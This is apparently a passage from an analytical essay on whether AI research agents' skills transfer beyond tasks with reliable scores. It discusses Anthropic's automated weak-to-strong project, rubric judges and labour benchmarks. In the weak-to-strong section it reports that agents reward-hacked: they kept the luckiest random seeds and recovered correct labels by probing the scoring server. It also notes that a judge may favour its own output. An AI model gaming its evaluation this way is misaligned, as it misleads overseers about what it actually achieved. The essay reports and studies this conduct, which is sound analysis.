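Anthropic found some improvement in a narrower kind of judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

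The level of these scores is weak evidence that the models choose better than researchers in general, because even an average suggestion can beat a choice already known to have gone badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of the time after a wrong turn and 20% of the time otherwise, it would beat researchers in most situations only if the researchers were going wrong about two-thirds of the time. A losing suggestion may still have been nearly as good as the researcher's choice.

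The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. It is about twice the standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Models seem to be improving at spotting a better next step, but the test doesn't cover the larger decision of which problem to investigate.

### Nine agents and one research problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published what it calls the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small model labelled examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model had to learn from them. The score was the share of the performance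 gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a result of 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or about 800 hours in total. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97%, and the work cost about $18,000. Another method recovered 93%. It had the strong model compare pairs of answers and rewarded it for keeping the same preference when their order was swapped.

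The gap between 23% and 97% overstates the agents' advantage as researchers, because the two people were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. This led to reward hacking that none of the researchers had predicted. Agents tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They also worked out correct labels by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the score rose.

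The team therefore tried two of the methods on new kinds of data, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed for code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

The team tried one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 78%, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, rather than that it can't work at that scale. They also note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit particular features of the data and models the agents had worked with.

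People also did more of the open-ended work than the headline result suggests. They chose the problem, created the score and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress. Once given a direction, the agents designed every experiment themselves. This is strong evidence that agents can do much of the research on a question once someone has defined a numerical score for it.

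Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful.

### Can rubrics and learned judges supply the score?

A rubric lists what good work should contain, so a person or a model can score work that has no single right answer. A judge trained alongside the model can also help, and J-Zero used one to make gains on tasks without checkable answers. If such scores were reliable enough, developers could run self-improvement loops on almost any kind of work.

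Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed up the April project by testing part of this idea on ten faults in AI behaviour, such as deception and flattery. There is no exact test for deception, but researchers have built many imperfect ones, some of which use a language model as the judge. For each fault, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks at once, without making it worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

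The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement a method achieved on each of three benchmarks. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on the third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by exploiting the weaknesses of just one test.

For all ten faults, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, when an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. Several imperfect measures together can apparently approximate a quality that none of them measures exactly.

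This is better evidence of transfer than the April project, but the unseen tests still measured deception, the fault that the training had targeted. The model became less deceptive, but the study doesn't show that it became better at anything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

The study also tested whether the agents needed human ideas. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 tries. In a fairer comparison, the agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. So agents may not need a person to choose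 the method once people have defined the fault and built the tests.

In one experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version. The auditor's scores also guided the search, so part of the 65% may come from adapting to the auditor.

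GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment in Epoch's trials could satisfy many items in a rubric covering the whole piece of work and still reach a false conclusion. Grading with a rubric catches such a mistake only if the rubric's author anticipated it or the grader notices it anyway. If the reward is the average over all the items, an agent can also raise its score by improving the easy parts without fixing the serious flaw.

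Rewarding only work that meets every item would prevent this, but the agent would learn more slowly. If it has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 items, it meets all of them in only 12% of its attempts. The other 88% would receive no reward, including attempts that missed just one item.

A model used to apply the rubric may also favor its own output over better human work, as Hong reports that models did in Epoch's November trial. A loop with such a judge would reward a model for working as it already does. Developers could test for this by mixing expert work into the training data and checking whether the judge ranks it above the model's output. To get evidence of transfer, they would then have to train a model with rubrics for one kind of open-ended work, such as research proposals, and have experts grade it on another, such as product design.

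### The evidence on the other side

AI can achieve a great deal in mathematics when the score is reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

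Nobody could have trained the agents on the answer to this problem, so a reliable checker can support real discoveries. Although the problem was open, it was not an open-ended task, because mathematicians had stated it precisely and a proof checker could verify a solution. A proof checker can't determine which questions are worth asking or whether a correct lemma will ever be useful.

Anthropic argues that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once failed to explain jokes, solve linguistic riddles or work out what people believe, and later became good at all of these. Anthropic adds that brilliant choices are rare in AI research, which depends mostly on the steady work of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

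The examples are encouraging but selective, since they include only skills that models did acquire. People have also written a lot that explains jokes and riddles, whereas research papers usually leave out failed attempts and options that nobody tried. AI agents could help fill this gap. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs record every failed idea, and suggest training later agents on those logs. They also question how much judgement is needed if agents can cheaply test many ideas. That argument is good when experiments are small, but it applies much less to a training run that a company can afford only once.

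The Remote Labor Index provides stronger evidence that AI is improving at some work that is hard to score. It consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, most of which have no automatic test. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, with the help of better harnesses.

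The index doesn't show what caused the improvement. Practice on code may have taught the models to plan and correct their mistakes, or their developers may have trained them on design work. The same uncertainty applies to robotics. According to Dong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 controlled robots directly in 2026 without any change to their weights. This would be impressive transfer if their training included no robot data, but it isn't known whether it did.

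Models are also getting better at learning from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a complex board game. The models practised and were tested on the same game, so the result doesn't show that what they learned transfers to other work.

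### "Not shown" and "impossible"

None of the experiments described here shows that stable transfer is impossible. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found came from particular models and training methods. People fixed many of the faults in the robot's harness, and Wang proposes experiments to test the remaining explanations. Epoch's tasks are hard for current models, but people do them every day. Nobody has an argument that covers larger models, broader practice and better judges, which researchers would need to show that transfer is impossible.

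The lack of such an argument doesn't make transfer likely, either. A developer could test for transfer by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one through practice loops on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary data. Human graders would then compare their work on projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, without knowing which copy had done it. If the first copy kept improving at code over many rounds but never did better than the second on those projects, and other developers found the same, transfer would start to look unlikely. If the first copy's lead on the projects grew from round to round, the case for general gains would be much stronger.
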